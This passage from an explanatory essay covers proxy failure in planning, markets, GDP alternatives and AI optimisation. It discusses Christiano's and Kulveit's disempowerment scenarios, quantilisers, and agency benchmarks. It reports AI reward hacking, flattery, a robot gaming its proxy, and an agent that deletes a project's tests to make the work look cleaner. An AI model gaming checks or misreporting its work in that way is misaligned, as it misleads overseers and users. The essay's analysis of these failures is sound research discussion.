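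John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that such cases share a mechanism, which they call *proxy failure*. Someone who can't directly observe a goal rewards or selects others by a proxy for it. There are usually several ways to raise the proxy, and some do little for the goal. Rewarding the proxy favours whichever way uses the fewest resources, which tends to make the proxy a less reliable guide to the goal.

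In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid residents for rat tails to reduce the rat population. Tailless rats soon appeared in the city, perhaps because catchers had left them alive to breed, and some people farmed rats for the bounty. Rewarding a measure can also defeat its purpose when nobody intends to cheat. Peahens may once have chosen mates with large tails because they were a sign of fitness, but this preference led to tails so large that they became a burden.

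John and colleagues claim only that this pressure is general. The proxy fails when nothing counteracts the pressure, and even then the failure is often partial. Their account fits both the English hospitals, where targets did more good than harm, and the Ryazan meat campaign. It is therefore useful for describing what the cases have in common, but it can't predict how bad a particular case will be.

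### Do easily measured goals win?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a stronger prediction in *What failure looks like* (2019). A political campaign can learn by trial and error how to win a person's vote, because it soon finds out whether an approach worked. It can't use trial and error to learn how to help that person decide whether the candidate would create the kind of society they want, because no quick result shows whether the help was good.

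The argument has four premises:

1. Trial and error works best for goals that people can measure easily and soon.
2. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful.
3. Institutions already favour such goals, so these goals will increasingly determine what happens.
4. Attempts to repair the proxies will eventually fail.

Christiano's examples include a police force that first reduces complaints by serving people better and later does so by suppressing them.

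People can lose influence without becoming poorer. Suppose two groups of organisations start with equal resources. Those with easily measured goals grow by 10 percent a year and the others by 5 percent. After thirty years the slower group has more than four times what it started with, but its share of total resources has fallen from a half to a fifth. Christiano likewise expects people to get richer for a while as they lose influence.

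The fourth premise is the weakest. Christiano accepts that people will at first notice problems, improve the proxies and ban some abuses. He expects this to stop working when the system becomes too complex for people to understand, because they will then have to rely on tools that are also optimised for easily measured goals. So far, people have understood the failures well enough. Facebook's staff worked out the effect of the angry-face reaction, and OpenAI identified the flattery.

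People can also judge a system by a measure that wasn't used to train it. A company might train a chatbot on users' immediate ratings, then follow a few thousand users for a year to see how they fare. That study would be too slow to use in training, so the chatbot would have little chance to learn to exploit it. The protection weakens if the company keeps adjusting the chatbot until the study gives a good result, because the study then becomes a target too.

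The experiment in which a chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories does not refute the first premise, even though AI helped people find out what was true. The researchers had already decided which beliefs were false, so they could measure success by whether people gave up those beliefs. It is much harder to train a system to help people with questions that nobody can yet answer.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

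*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the institutions also need people's work. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. If AI replaced most workers, those workers would lose both their bargaining power and the income they use to influence what companies produce.

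Kulveit and colleagues add that AI would more effectively pursue any harmful goals these institutions already reward. Trouble in one institution would spread to others, as when tobacco companies used their money to influence both laws and public attitudes. Output could keep growing while people lost control of it, so the usual economic figures would not reveal the loss. They argue that this could permanently disempower humanity and perhaps lead to its extinction.

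The comparison depends largely on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues cite *rentier states*, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Being needed is also weak protection. The Chinese state depended on peasants for its grain in 1959 and still took so much that millions starved. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that systems which neglect basic needs eventually collapse, and many people can die before that happens.

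Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments support them, partly because they vote. The argument therefore succeeds only if AI weakens voting and law as well as workers' bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to. If people lived on state payments funded by AI companies' profits, they would depend on a state that no longer relied on their taxes.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) objects that even without wages, some people would still own shares and other assets. AI systems could not build up wealth if they earned nothing, and governments could heavily tax any that did earn money. On this view, power would be concentrated among a few people instead of passing out of human hands. The author guesses that a world in which all humans lose power, even though AI reliably does what people intend, is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power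 or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose power, but people who own no shares could still lose theirs.

The same critique argues that people could respond to gradual harms as they appear. The philosopher Petr Jedlička also objects, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In practice, people interpret their situation and organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička thinks that today's threatened workers may be better able to organise because many are highly skilled. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries, since the European Union's tradition of protecting workers may help it absorb the shock.

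These examples make a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and automated police to make revolt even harder.

### Whose losses count, and for how long?

In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) argues that the problem lies in the objective itself. He says that before a system optimises anything, someone should establish how far ahead it counts consequences, whose welfare it counts and which losses are irreversible. He uses social media as an example of getting the first two wrong.

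Suppose someone gains 4 units of enjoyment from a late-night feed this month, then loses 1 unit in each of the next six months through poor sleep. A company that counts only the first month records +4, but the total over seven months is −2. If the person's partner also loses half a unit in each of the seven months, the combined total is −5.5.

Chang's main example of an irreversible loss is an AI agent that is asked to tidy up a software project and deletes the project's tests. This makes the files look cleaner but removes the way to find out what no longer works. Chang proposes a separate layer of software to check objectives before a system acts on them. The paper gives no detailed formulas or experimental results, so it offers a way of thinking about the problem but no evidence that the layer would work.

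One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system would consider the long term and other people anyway, because both affect whether it reaches its goals. Chang replies that an intelligent system can pursue any goal, including a bad one. Self-interest does seem to give a platform a reason to consider the long term, since driving users away loses it next year's advertising revenue. It gives the platform much less reason to consider other people, because a partner who never uses the app brings in no revenue in any year.

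Chang's diagnosis fits planning less well. The stated objective of Soviet and Chinese leaders covered the whole population and future generations, and during the Great Leap Forward Chinese leaders asked people to make sacrifices for later prosperity. But the leaders lacked accurate news of the harvest and people who could safely object. Chang's framework includes independent checks and protection against corrupt authority, but he admits it is hard to identify legitimate authority when those in charge have captured the institution.

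### Firms also pursue one number

Most firms in a market economy pursue profit, yet market economies have generally supplied consumers better than planned ones did. This might suggest that the problem is bad numbers rather than the use of a single number.

Profit reflects far more information than tonnage. Because customers, workers and suppliers can all refuse a deal, a firm makes a profit only if customers will pay more for its product than it must pay everyone who helps to make it. Rivals can win customers by offering something better. Many firms also try different things, so one manager's mistake need not be repeated by every firm.

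These pressures also limit bad targets inside firms, but Soviet whaling fleets did not face them. In a 2023 University of Bonn interview, *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?*, John's co-author Oliver Braganza points out that a firm would not survive if its internal targets led it to make unusable products.

Braganza adds that profit is itself a proxy for welfare. It leaves out costs to people who neither buy from the firm nor sell to it. Suppose a tannery sells leather for 100, pays 80 for labour and materials, and does 30 worth of damage to a fishery downstream. Its profit is 20, but people as a whole are 10 worse off. Competition doesn't correct this, since a tannery that paid to clean its waste would have higher costs than its rivals.

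Law can correct this by making each tannery pay for the damage it does. This one must then pay 30 or clean up. If a filter that prevents all the damage costs 12, the tannery will install it and still make a profit of 8. Braganza mentions carbon taxes as an example. But someone has to measure the damage, and a company may find it cheaper to lobby against the tax than to buy the filter.

Bankruptcy also protects outsiders poorly, because it comes only after the damage is done and owners usually can't lose more than they have invested. Suppose a firm worth £10 million can take a risk with a 99 percent chance of earning £1 million and a 1 percent chance of doing £1 billion of damage. The owners gain £0.89 million on average, since they lose at most £10 million, but society as a whole, including the owners, loses about £9 million on average.

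Markets can also reduce agency in ways that profit doesn't show. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, Ngo (2026) argues that efficiency gains are usually easy to count, but losses of independence are not. One of his examples is a tax on land values, which many economists favour because it doesn't discourage work. If a community hall earns £10,000 a year and the shop next door earns £100,000, a 20 percent income tax takes £2,000 from the hall and £20,000 from the shop. A land tax that raised the same £22,000 from their identical plots would take £11,000 from each. That is more than the hall earns, so it would probably have to close.

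Ngo sees the closure as a group losing the ability to live by its own aims, while an economist might see it as a move to a more productive use of the land. He adds that such groups can try out ideas that commercial pressure would rule out. A government could exempt community halls from a land tax, though it would first have to recognise what they contribute, so the example doesn't settle whether land taxes are good policy.

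Some of the Soviet Union's failures came from a lack of markets, but social media and AI companies already face rivals, lawsuits and the risk of bankruptcy. Their failures arise where market pressures are weak or harmful. For example, users may stay on a platform because they would leave only if others did too, and a cautious company may fear falling behind its rivals.

### What the cases can't show

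Writers on this subject chose these cases largely because something had gone wrong. If they looked only for failures, they would find three whether one target in ten failed or nine in ten did. The cases can help explain how targets fail, but they can't show how often it happens. Comparisons within a case are more informative. In Chicago, for instance, researchers could compare tested subjects with untested ones under the same policy, whatever the overall result.

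Coercion explains much of the harm done by central planning, so the deaths in China and the silence in Ryazan are poor guides to a company whose staff can resign or leak documents to a newspaper. The ratchet effect applies more widely. A salesperson in a free country whose target rises after a good year also has a reason to delay a sale until January.

The evidence that social media causes harm is much weaker for hostility between political parties than for unwanted posts and lost time. Even if the cases share a mechanism, the amount of harm depends on what the measure leaves out and on whether people can resist, so the damage that planning did is not evidence of how much damage social media does.

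AI capability may also be a better target than steel or engagement because it has so many uses, including finding problems that planners have missed. A capable AI system could compare harvest reports with satellite images to discover that a village is hungry, or find a pattern in thousands of complaints. Steel has many uses too, but producing more of it doesn't help a planner discover such problems.

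In the imaginary city that values happiness and beauty, enough growth of this kind could make up for an omitted good. With 20 units of resources, the best split was an even one, worth about 6.64. If AI increased the resources to 200 and planners still maximised happiness alone, beauty would fall to zero but happiness would reach about 7.64. People would be better off than with the even split of 20 units, although an even split of all 200 would be worth about 13.29.

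This works because the true value in that example is happiness plus beauty, so more of one can make up for less of the other. If it were happiness multiplied by beauty, a city without beauty would be worth nothing however rich it became. Greater capability could probably compensate for some losses, such as the fun of rebuilding an old video game by hand. It is harder to see how greater capability could compensate for losing the ability to redirect AI, because people need to redirect AI to get what they want from that capability.

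## What would a broader account of outcomes include?

The longest search for a broader measure has been for an alternative to *gross domestic product* (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a given period. In 1934 the economist Simon Kuznets prepared the first official estimates of American national income and warned Congress that it could infer very little about the nation's welfare from them. More than ninety years later, governments still watch GDP more closely than any other number, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*.

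GDP counts what people pay for, whether or not it makes them better off. *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* (Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon, 2026) points out that GDP rises when a company fells a forest or cleans up an oil spill, but not when a parent looks after their own child. Suppose two neighbours care for their own children, then start paying each other £15,000 a year to look after the other's children instead. GDP rises by £30,000 a year, although the children get no more care than before.

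In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economist Joseph Stiglitz to lead a commission on better measures, with Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. In its 2009 report, the commission urged governments to focus less on production and more on people's well-being and whether it could last. In Scientific American's *GDP Is the Wrong Tool for Measuring What Matters*, Stiglitz argues that even a count of Americans who might struggle to refinance their mortgages would have exposed the weakness behind the growth that preceded the 2008 crash. The value of that count is easier to see in hindsight, since someone would have had to pick it out of thousands of statistics beforehand.

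Some people also prefer not to know. In the 1990s Stiglitz advised President Clinton and worked on a "green" GDP that would subtract the cost of pollution and used-up resources. He recalls that the work stopped after members of Congress from coal states threatened to cut his council's funding if it continued.

### The United Nations dashboard

The most recent large attempt at a broader account of outcomes is *Counting What Counts* (May 2026), by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which the UN Secretary-General appointed in 2025. *Counting What Counts* presents a dashboard of 31 indicators. Close to half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which countries already report on.

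| Part of the dashboard | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, unpaid care work, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1 percent, women's pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Produced capital, environmental assets, trust in other people |

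The last row fills one of GDP's largest gaps by including several indicators that are stocks. A country that sold its timber and let its forests shrink would see the loss next to the income. Trust also gives some idea of how well people can coordinate.

The dashboard's 31 indicators cover agency and information less well. None covers free elections, a free press or whether people can safely criticise an official. The group accepts that its five indicators for peace, human rights and the planet give only a partial view, and that abuses such as torture need other kinds of monitoring. It also reports that many people it consulted warned against politically sensitive indicators, which may help to explain these omissions. Because of this gap, the dashboard would have had trouble detecting what went wrong in Ryazan, where officials punished a man for asking where the meat was.

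The dashboard is also slower than GDP, which statisticians publish every quarter. Several of the new indicators currently arrive two to four years late, so a government could leave office before learning that loneliness had risen.

### One index or a dashboard?

Stiglitz defends dashboards with the example of a car that is travelling at 70 miles an hour and has enough fuel for 200 miles. A driver can use either number, but their sum, 270, is useless.

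The example is a little unfair, because governments have to choose between policies that improve one thing and worsen another. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP admits that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators rise and others fall. GDP is influential partly because it is a single number that people can easily compare.

The group therefore recommended developing a few headline figures, but its members could not agree on any. One option was to adjust household income for inequality. A simple version multiplies income by (1 − G) / (1 − R), where G is the country's Gini index (0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all) and R is a fixed reference level. If R is 0.36, a country with an average income of $20,000 and a Gini index of 0.40 scores $18,750, while one with an average income of $18,000 and a Gini index of 0.30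 scores about $19,690. The poorer country ranks higher, and whether it should depends on how much one dislikes inequality.

Governments disagree too. The United Nations (2026) reports that some want no headline number, some want a few and others want a single index. Talks resumed in November and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

### What the Human Development Index shows about averages

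The best-known alternative to GDP is the Human Development Index, which the UN Development Programme launched in 1990. According to UNDP's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports*, the index measures health by life expectancy, knowledge by two measures of schooling, and living standards by national income per person.

Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of a country's three scores (their sum divided by three). VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that this made the dimensions perfect substitutes, so a gain in the income score could make up for an equal loss in the health score at any level. *Improving the Measurement of Human Development* (Herrero, Martínez and Villar, 2010) proposed the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, and the index switched to it that year.

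The table compares the two for a country that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. It adds a third rule, which counts only the lowest score.

| Rule | Overall score | Gain from raising the weak score by 0.1 | Gain from raising one strong score by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

With the arithmetic mean, a government can raise its score by improving whichever dimension is easiest. The geometric mean gives it nearly three times as much credit for improving the weak one.

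The change started an argument, partly on the website of New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI). Critics said that the new formula made Africa look worse than it should. A defender of the index replied in NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that people should judge a method by its principles, whether or not they like the results. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) held the data constant and found that the new mean alone substantially lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

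The economist Martin Ravallion raised the more serious problem that the new formula puts a very low value on longer life in poor countries. The index currently gives a health score of 0 for a life expectancy of 20 years and 1 for 85. Its income score rises with the logarithm of income per person, from 0 at $100 a year to 1 at $75,000. Suppose a very poor country scores 0.5 for health and 0.1 for income (about $194 per person), and its life expectancy then falls by six and a half years, lowering its health score to 0.4.

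With the arithmetic mean, income would have to rise by $182 per person to restore the index to its previous value. With the geometric mean, $35 is enough, because 0.4 × 0.125 equals 0.5 × 0.1. The geometric mean is most sensitive to gains on the weakest dimension, here income, so a small amount of extra money offsets a large loss of life in the index. The cube root makes this exchange hard to see, though hardly anyone would accept it if asked directly.

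### Measuring solidarity and agency

The Human Development Index leaves out people's relationships and most of their freedom. *Recoupling Economic and Social Prosperity* (Lima de Miranda and Snower, 2020) proposes a dashboard, SAGE, that includes both. It measures solidarity, agency, material gain and environmental sustainability.

| Goal | Meaning | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Solidarity | Belonging to a society and having its support | Surveys on giving and helping, social support and trust in others |
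| Agency | Influencing one's own life through one's own efforts | Job insecurity, vulnerable employment, schooling, life expectancy and confidence in institutions |
| Material gain | Economic prosperity | GDP per person |
| Environmental sustainability | Living within the planet's limits | The Environmental Performance Index, an existing ranking of countries |

The Kiel Institute's *Measuring what we treasure* adds that researchers can measure solidarity and agency every year across many countries, so these need not be left out on the grounds that they can't be measured.

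Lima de Miranda and Snower keep the four separate because they think each is nearly worthless without the others. For example, agency means little to someone who is starving, and a good meal means less to someone in solitary confinement. In their illustrative model, balanced well-being equals the lowest of a person's suitably scaled scores for consumption, solidarity and agency, as in the last row of the earlier table. They accept that in reality people can trade one goal for another within some range.

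The model also shows how economic growth can reduce solidarity. Suppose ten skilled and ten unskilled people in a town each give five hours a week to its clubs and charities, making 100 hours. New technology then raises skilled workers' pay, so they work more and give only two hours each, which cuts the total to 70. By the usual economic reckoning, ten people have gained and nobody has lost, since unskilled workers earn what they did before. But the unskilled workers have lost nearly a third of the town's community life. Even the skilled workers may be worse off, because each also loses the hours that other skilled workers have withdrawn.

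Beinhocker (2020), in *Toward a New Ontological Framework for the Economic Good*, argues that SAGE is better than most dashboards because it is based on a theory. Dashboard designers usually pick a set of good things without explaining why they include education, say, and leave out something else. GDP is also based on a theory, in which people maximise their satisfaction by buying what they want. SAGE's theory is instead drawn from research on human motives and the evolution of cooperation.

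He also faults SAGE for still measuring prosperity by GDP, and would prefer to measure whether people have adequate food, housing and health. He would expand solidarity to include whether people feel they are treated fairly, and agency to include gender and racial equality. He is least convinced by the mathematical model, because he doubts that people make decisions by maximising anything.

Another problem is that the agency index mostly measures what helps people act, not whether anyone can stop them. Soviet workers had secure jobs and plenty of schooling, so they might have scored quite well on those two indicators even though they could not refuse an order or change the plan. The index's question about confidence in institutions would not help much where people were afraid to answer honestly.

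### What changed when governments used broader accounts

Bhutan has gone furthest in adopting a broader account of outcomes. Its Gross National Happiness index covers nine areas of life with 33 indicators, and officials have also scored draft policies on their likely effects on matters such as stress, culture and the environment. According to a widely repeated account, 19 of 24 officials favoured joining the World Trade Organization before scoring the idea this way, and 19 opposed it afterwards. This is the clearest case of a broader set of measures reversing a decision, though it can't show whether the second decision was better.

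Money still mattered a lot in Bhutan's decisions. In 2022 the country raised its daily fee for most foreign tourists to $200, in keeping with its policy of having few visitors who spend a lot. A year later it halved the fee because it needed more tourists. The index also covers only people who live in Bhutan, so it leaves out roughly 100,000 Nepali speakers who fled or were expelled in the early 1990s, before the index existed. The choice of whom to survey can create as large a blind spot as the omission of an indicator.

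New Zealand built well-being indicators into its budget process in 2019. Ministers had to show how their spending requests would serve priorities such as mental health and child poverty, and the budget set aside NZ$1.9 billion for mental health. That funding is hard to credit to the indicators, because the governing parties had promised to act on mental health before the 2017 election and had already held an inquiry.

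The government still kept its limit on public debt. A tax review that used the Treasury's well-being framework recommended a broad tax on capital gains, but the prime minister ruled it out for lack of political support. After the 2023 election, a new government dropped the "Wellbeing Budget" label and made tax cuts the centrepiece of its first budget. Stiglitz suggests that the emphasis on well-being may partly explain why New Zealand had relatively few deaths from COVID-19, but the country also benefited from being an island and closing its borders early.

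In Britain, the Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) draws on 59 measures published annually and seven headline measures published quarterly. Mexico has found that it can already match 21 of the UN group's 31 indicators. Both cases are evidence that governments can collect the numbers, which is easier than acting on them.

### Social and planetary limits for AI

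*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the criticism of GDP to AI. Researchers usually describe alignment as making an AI system act on human values. O'Neill and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to work in an economy that pursues endless growth, because companies will build AI to serve that goal.

One proposal is to guide AI by the *Doughnut*, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the minimum people need of things such as health, education and energy. Its outer ring marks how much pressure the planet can take, for example from greenhouse gases and water use. The aim is to get everyone into the space between the rings. Any point in that space is good enough, so an AI system that pursued this aim would have no reason to push one quantity to an extreme. Economists call settling for a good-enough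 outcome *satisficing*. How to build a system that does this is a separate technical question.

To show how the diagram would work, O'Neill and colleagues invented a scenario in which AI improves health, education, access to energy and connectivity but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. It also eases pressure on land and reduces nutrient pollution, but uses more water and adds to climate change. A capability score or a GDP figure would combine these effects or miss them. The Doughnut would show each effect separately, so people could see it and argue about it.

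The Doughnut's thresholds remove the need to weigh one goal against another only when every limit can be met at once. At present, humanity exceeds seven of nine planetary boundaries, and billions of people lack essentials. Suppose an AI system could build a desalination plant that gives 100,000 people clean water but adds to emissions that are already too high. The plant would count as a gain on one ring and a loss on the other, and someone would still have to decide which matters more.

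O'Neill and colleagues would also cap the energy that data centres use, run AI laboratories as non-profits and favour AI tools over agents that act for people. They say a catastrophe is harder to imagine if AI's task is to get humanity into the Doughnut than if its task is to maximise GDP. That is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it. Their case also depends on the disputed view that rich countries can stop pursuing growth without harming people. The economist Paul Krugman, for instance, has argued that strict environmental policies could lower living standards somewhat.

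### Testing whether models support people

Other researchers have tried to measure what a model does for the person using it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, tests six kinds of behaviour:

- asking questions when a request is unclear
- not trying to change the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging the user to learn
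- keeping social boundaries, for instance by not acting as the user's partner

Language models write the users' messages and grade the assistants' answers, which makes it cheap to run thousands of tests. The assistants gave low to moderate support for users' agency overall, and more capable models did not consistently give more support. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding attempts to change users' values. A company that published only the overall score could advertise ranking first without disclosing that it ranked last on one of the measures.

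It is also debatable whether that last place is a fault. If a user plans to cut off a friend over a small insult, some people would want the assistant to question the plan, and others would call that interference. The six behaviours can conflict, so designing the test means deciding what agency requires.

The *Flourishing AI Benchmark* (2025) contains 1,229 questions about seven areas of life, including health, relationships, money, character and faith. It combines the results with a geometric mean, as the Human Development Index does, so a shortfall in a weak area lowers a model's total more than the same shortfall in a stronger one. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100, and none did acceptably in every area. Faith and spirituality was among the weakest areas, and low scores there reduce a model's total even though someone who isn't religious may not regard them as a loss.

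*HumaneBench* (2025) tests how easily instructions can weaken a model's protection of users' well-being. Models did better when instructed to put users' well-being first, but about two thirds became actively harmful when instructed to disregard it. A model's behaviour towards users therefore depends partly on the company that writes its instructions.

All these tests covered models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. They also grade what a model writes, which may not match what happens to the user afterwards. The experiment with Turkish students was more informative about learning because it measured how they did in an exam without AI. Such experiments take months, though, while a company can run a benchmark overnight. The benchmarks could help find problems early if somebody checks now and then that high scores go with better outcomes for real people.

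### Objections to counting more

Any list of outcomes leaves something out. van Hoften, Pouw and Rammelt (2026), in *Bridging beyond GDP and degrowth*, reviewed 58 alternatives to GDP and found large gaps in how they cover environmental limits, justice and democracy. Only two, one of them related to the Doughnut, systematically included all four of the reviewers' criteria. The reviewers took those criteria from writers who reject economic growth as a goal, and other economists would choose different ones. A longer list of outcomes still helps if it includes the goods most likely to be harmed, and publishing it lets people point out what is missing.

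Choosing weights is a political act, whoever does it. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP describes several methods. Equal weights are simple but arbitrary. Weights that a computer derives from patterns in the data still involve a value judgement, which is harder to see because the weights look neutral. Asking experts or the public makes the judgement visible, though the answers depend on who is asked and how.

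Alexandrova (2022), in *Why public policy shouldn't be guided by master numbers*, fears that a single index lets experts settle disputes in which everyone should have a say. She criticises the Wellby, a measure endorsed by the British Treasury and equal to one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. She imagines a town considering a library that would make residents better informed but worsen their mental health. If the library lowered average life satisfaction by 0.01 in a town of 10,000, the loss would be 100 Wellbys a year. The Treasury's guidance has valued a Wellby at about £13,000, which puts the harm at £1.3 million a year. That figure reflects how satisfied residents feel, but as citizens they might still decide that being well informed matters more.

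Supporters of the Wellby reply that it is imperfect but counts everyone equally and is better than the alternatives. They have a point, because refusing to set weights doesn't get rid of them. If the town funds a clinic instead of a library, it has put a value on each, even if nobody wrote it down. An index can at least make those values explicit enough to challenge. Alexandrova would rather keep several indicators and debate publicly what to do whenever they conflict.

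More measures can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Suppose each of the UN group's 31 indicators were equally likely to rise or fall in a given year, independently of the others. A government that achieved nothing could still announce at least ten improvements in more than 98 percent of years. One remedy is to name a few headline measures in advance, as Britain has done with its seven, and to say which minister is responsible for each.

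Finally, a broader index can itself become a target. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business in them, and governments competed to move up. It ended the ranking in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered several countries' data, including China's, which they changed under pressure from the bank's leaders. A governor whose job depended on a happiness survey would be just as tempted to manipulate it. Governments could attach no rewards or punishments to some measures, as with Chicago's second exam, and leave them to statisticians whom ministers can't dismiss.

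## How can a system pursue a measure without pushing it too far?

People can push a broad measure too far, just as they can a narrow one. Other proposals limit how hard a system pursues its target, or replace the target with a safer one. They all require some knowledge of the true value, but some require much less than others.

### Floors and good-enough targets

The simplest limit is a floor, a minimum level for a good that the target leaves out. In the imaginary city with 20 units of resources, planners who maximised happiness alone reduced beauty to zero and ended with a true value of about 4.25. Suppose a law now requires at least 2 units of beauty. Those 2 units use 2² = 4 units of resources, which leaves 16 for happiness. Happiness reaches 4, because 2⁴ = 16, and the true value is 6.

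The people who write this law don't need to know how much happiness a unit of beauty is worth. A rough idea of the minimum is enough, since a floor of 3 gives a true value of 6.58 and a floor of 4 gives 6 again. But a floor of 5 is too high, because it would take 32 units of resources and no plan could meet it.

The planners have no reason to provide more than the minimum, so beauty will end up at exactly 2. Any good without a minimum, such as quiet streets, will still fall as far as it can. Someone also has to check that the city meets the minimum, which gives people a reason to game that figure too.

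Satisficing, or stopping at good enough, limits the target. The planners might stop once happiness reaches 3.5. A city that starts with 3 units of each can get there without losing any beauty, and is then worth 6.5. But a city with 3.5 units of happiness and no beauty would also pass. Satisficing removes the reason to give up beauty for ever smaller gains in happiness, but it doesn't prevent it.

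A threshold also affects people differently depending on how easily they can reach it. A comment on the blog post *when to use quantilization* gives the example of teachers who earn a bonus if their pupils' scores pass a cut-off. Good teachers who care about real learning can expect to pass without teaching to the test, so they have little reason to do it, but weaker teachers still have a strong incentive to teach to the test.

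According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of its work, an AI system that only has to reach a threshold might build a second system that maximises the measure, because maximising is a very effective way to pass a threshold.

### Quantilisers

In the paper that MIRI was summarising, its researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise form of satisficing. A *quantiliser* starts from a set of actions that people trust, such as those a person might plausibly take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions the person might take.

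An AI system that trades shares might rank its plans by expected profit, which leaves out the damage a market crash would do to other people. In this example, its trusted set is 1,000 plans that experienced traders are equally likely to choose. One plan would cause a crash that does 1,000 points of harm. The table uses invented profits and shows the worst case, in which this plan also has the highest expected profit.

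| Plans the system picks from | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Expected harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 (q = 1) | 50 | 0.1% | 1 | 49 |
| Top 100 (q = 0.1) | 80 | 1% | 10 | 70 |
| Top 10 (q = 0.01) | 90 | 10% | 100 | −10 |
| Top plan only | 95 | 100% | 1,000 | −905 |

A quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted set, or ten times when q is 0.1. To see why, let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted set and h(a) the harm it does, which can't be negative. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top share q and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. It therefore picks any action a with a probability of at most D(a)/q, so its expected harm is at most the sum of h(a) × D(a)/q over all actions, which is 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted set.

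This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the trusted set to a large heap of apples in which only one is rotten, so a random pick is very likely to be safe. Other ways of combining imitation with maximising may not offer this protection. Carey points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) that a system which maximises a weighted sum of its score and its resemblance to people can settle on one action and take it every time, with no limit on the damage if that action is harmful.

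Designers need a trusted set that does little harm on average, and they need a rough estimate of that harm to choose the best q. In the table, a q of 0.1 is better than 0.01 only because the crash does so much harm.

The protection can fail when a system makes many decisions in a row, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose traders take a certain risky step one time in ten, and ten such steps in a row cause a crash. If the traders decide independently each time, the chance of ten risky steps in a row is one in 10 billion. If the risky step always has the highest expected profit, a quantiliser with a q of 0.1 takes it every time and the crash is certain. Applying the method to whole sequences of steps restores the tenfold limit, but designers then need a trusted set of sequences.

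Unmeasured benefits cause a different problem. Suppose half of a school's usual lesson plans do 100 points of unmeasured good and the other half do 100 points of unmeasured harm, so the average is zero. If the harmful plans produce higher test scores, a quantiliser with a q of 0.1 will choose only from them. Carey proves that when unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, exact imitation is the only strategy that guarantees any minimum result.

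Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a maximiser learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilisers got better true scores than maximisers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, at a q of 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two.

In a close relative of this method, called *best-of-N*, a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. An answer must be among the N to be returned, so the system returns any particular answer at most N times as often as the language model would by itself. With ten answers, expected harm is at most ten times that of the language model by itself, the same limit as for a q of 0.1.

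*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that as optimisation pressure increases, true reward can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It proposes ways to stop near the peak when there is one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead proposes lowering the scores of answers that are unlike the model's usual output. Finding the peak requires some evidence of how good the answers are, and lowering the scores of unusual answers also penalises good, original ones.

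*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that optimising less hard is probably not worthwhile, because it weakens all of a system's planning. The paper describes a narrower limit, in which an AI system learns only from near-term results and an overseer's approval. This can prevent the system from learning elaborate schemes with delayed rewards, but the overseer must be able to tell good steps from bad ones.

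### Changing the proxy or stopping

People can also keep maximising a proxy but monitor how well it works. Neth considers three ways to do this and finds that each needs some information about the true value.

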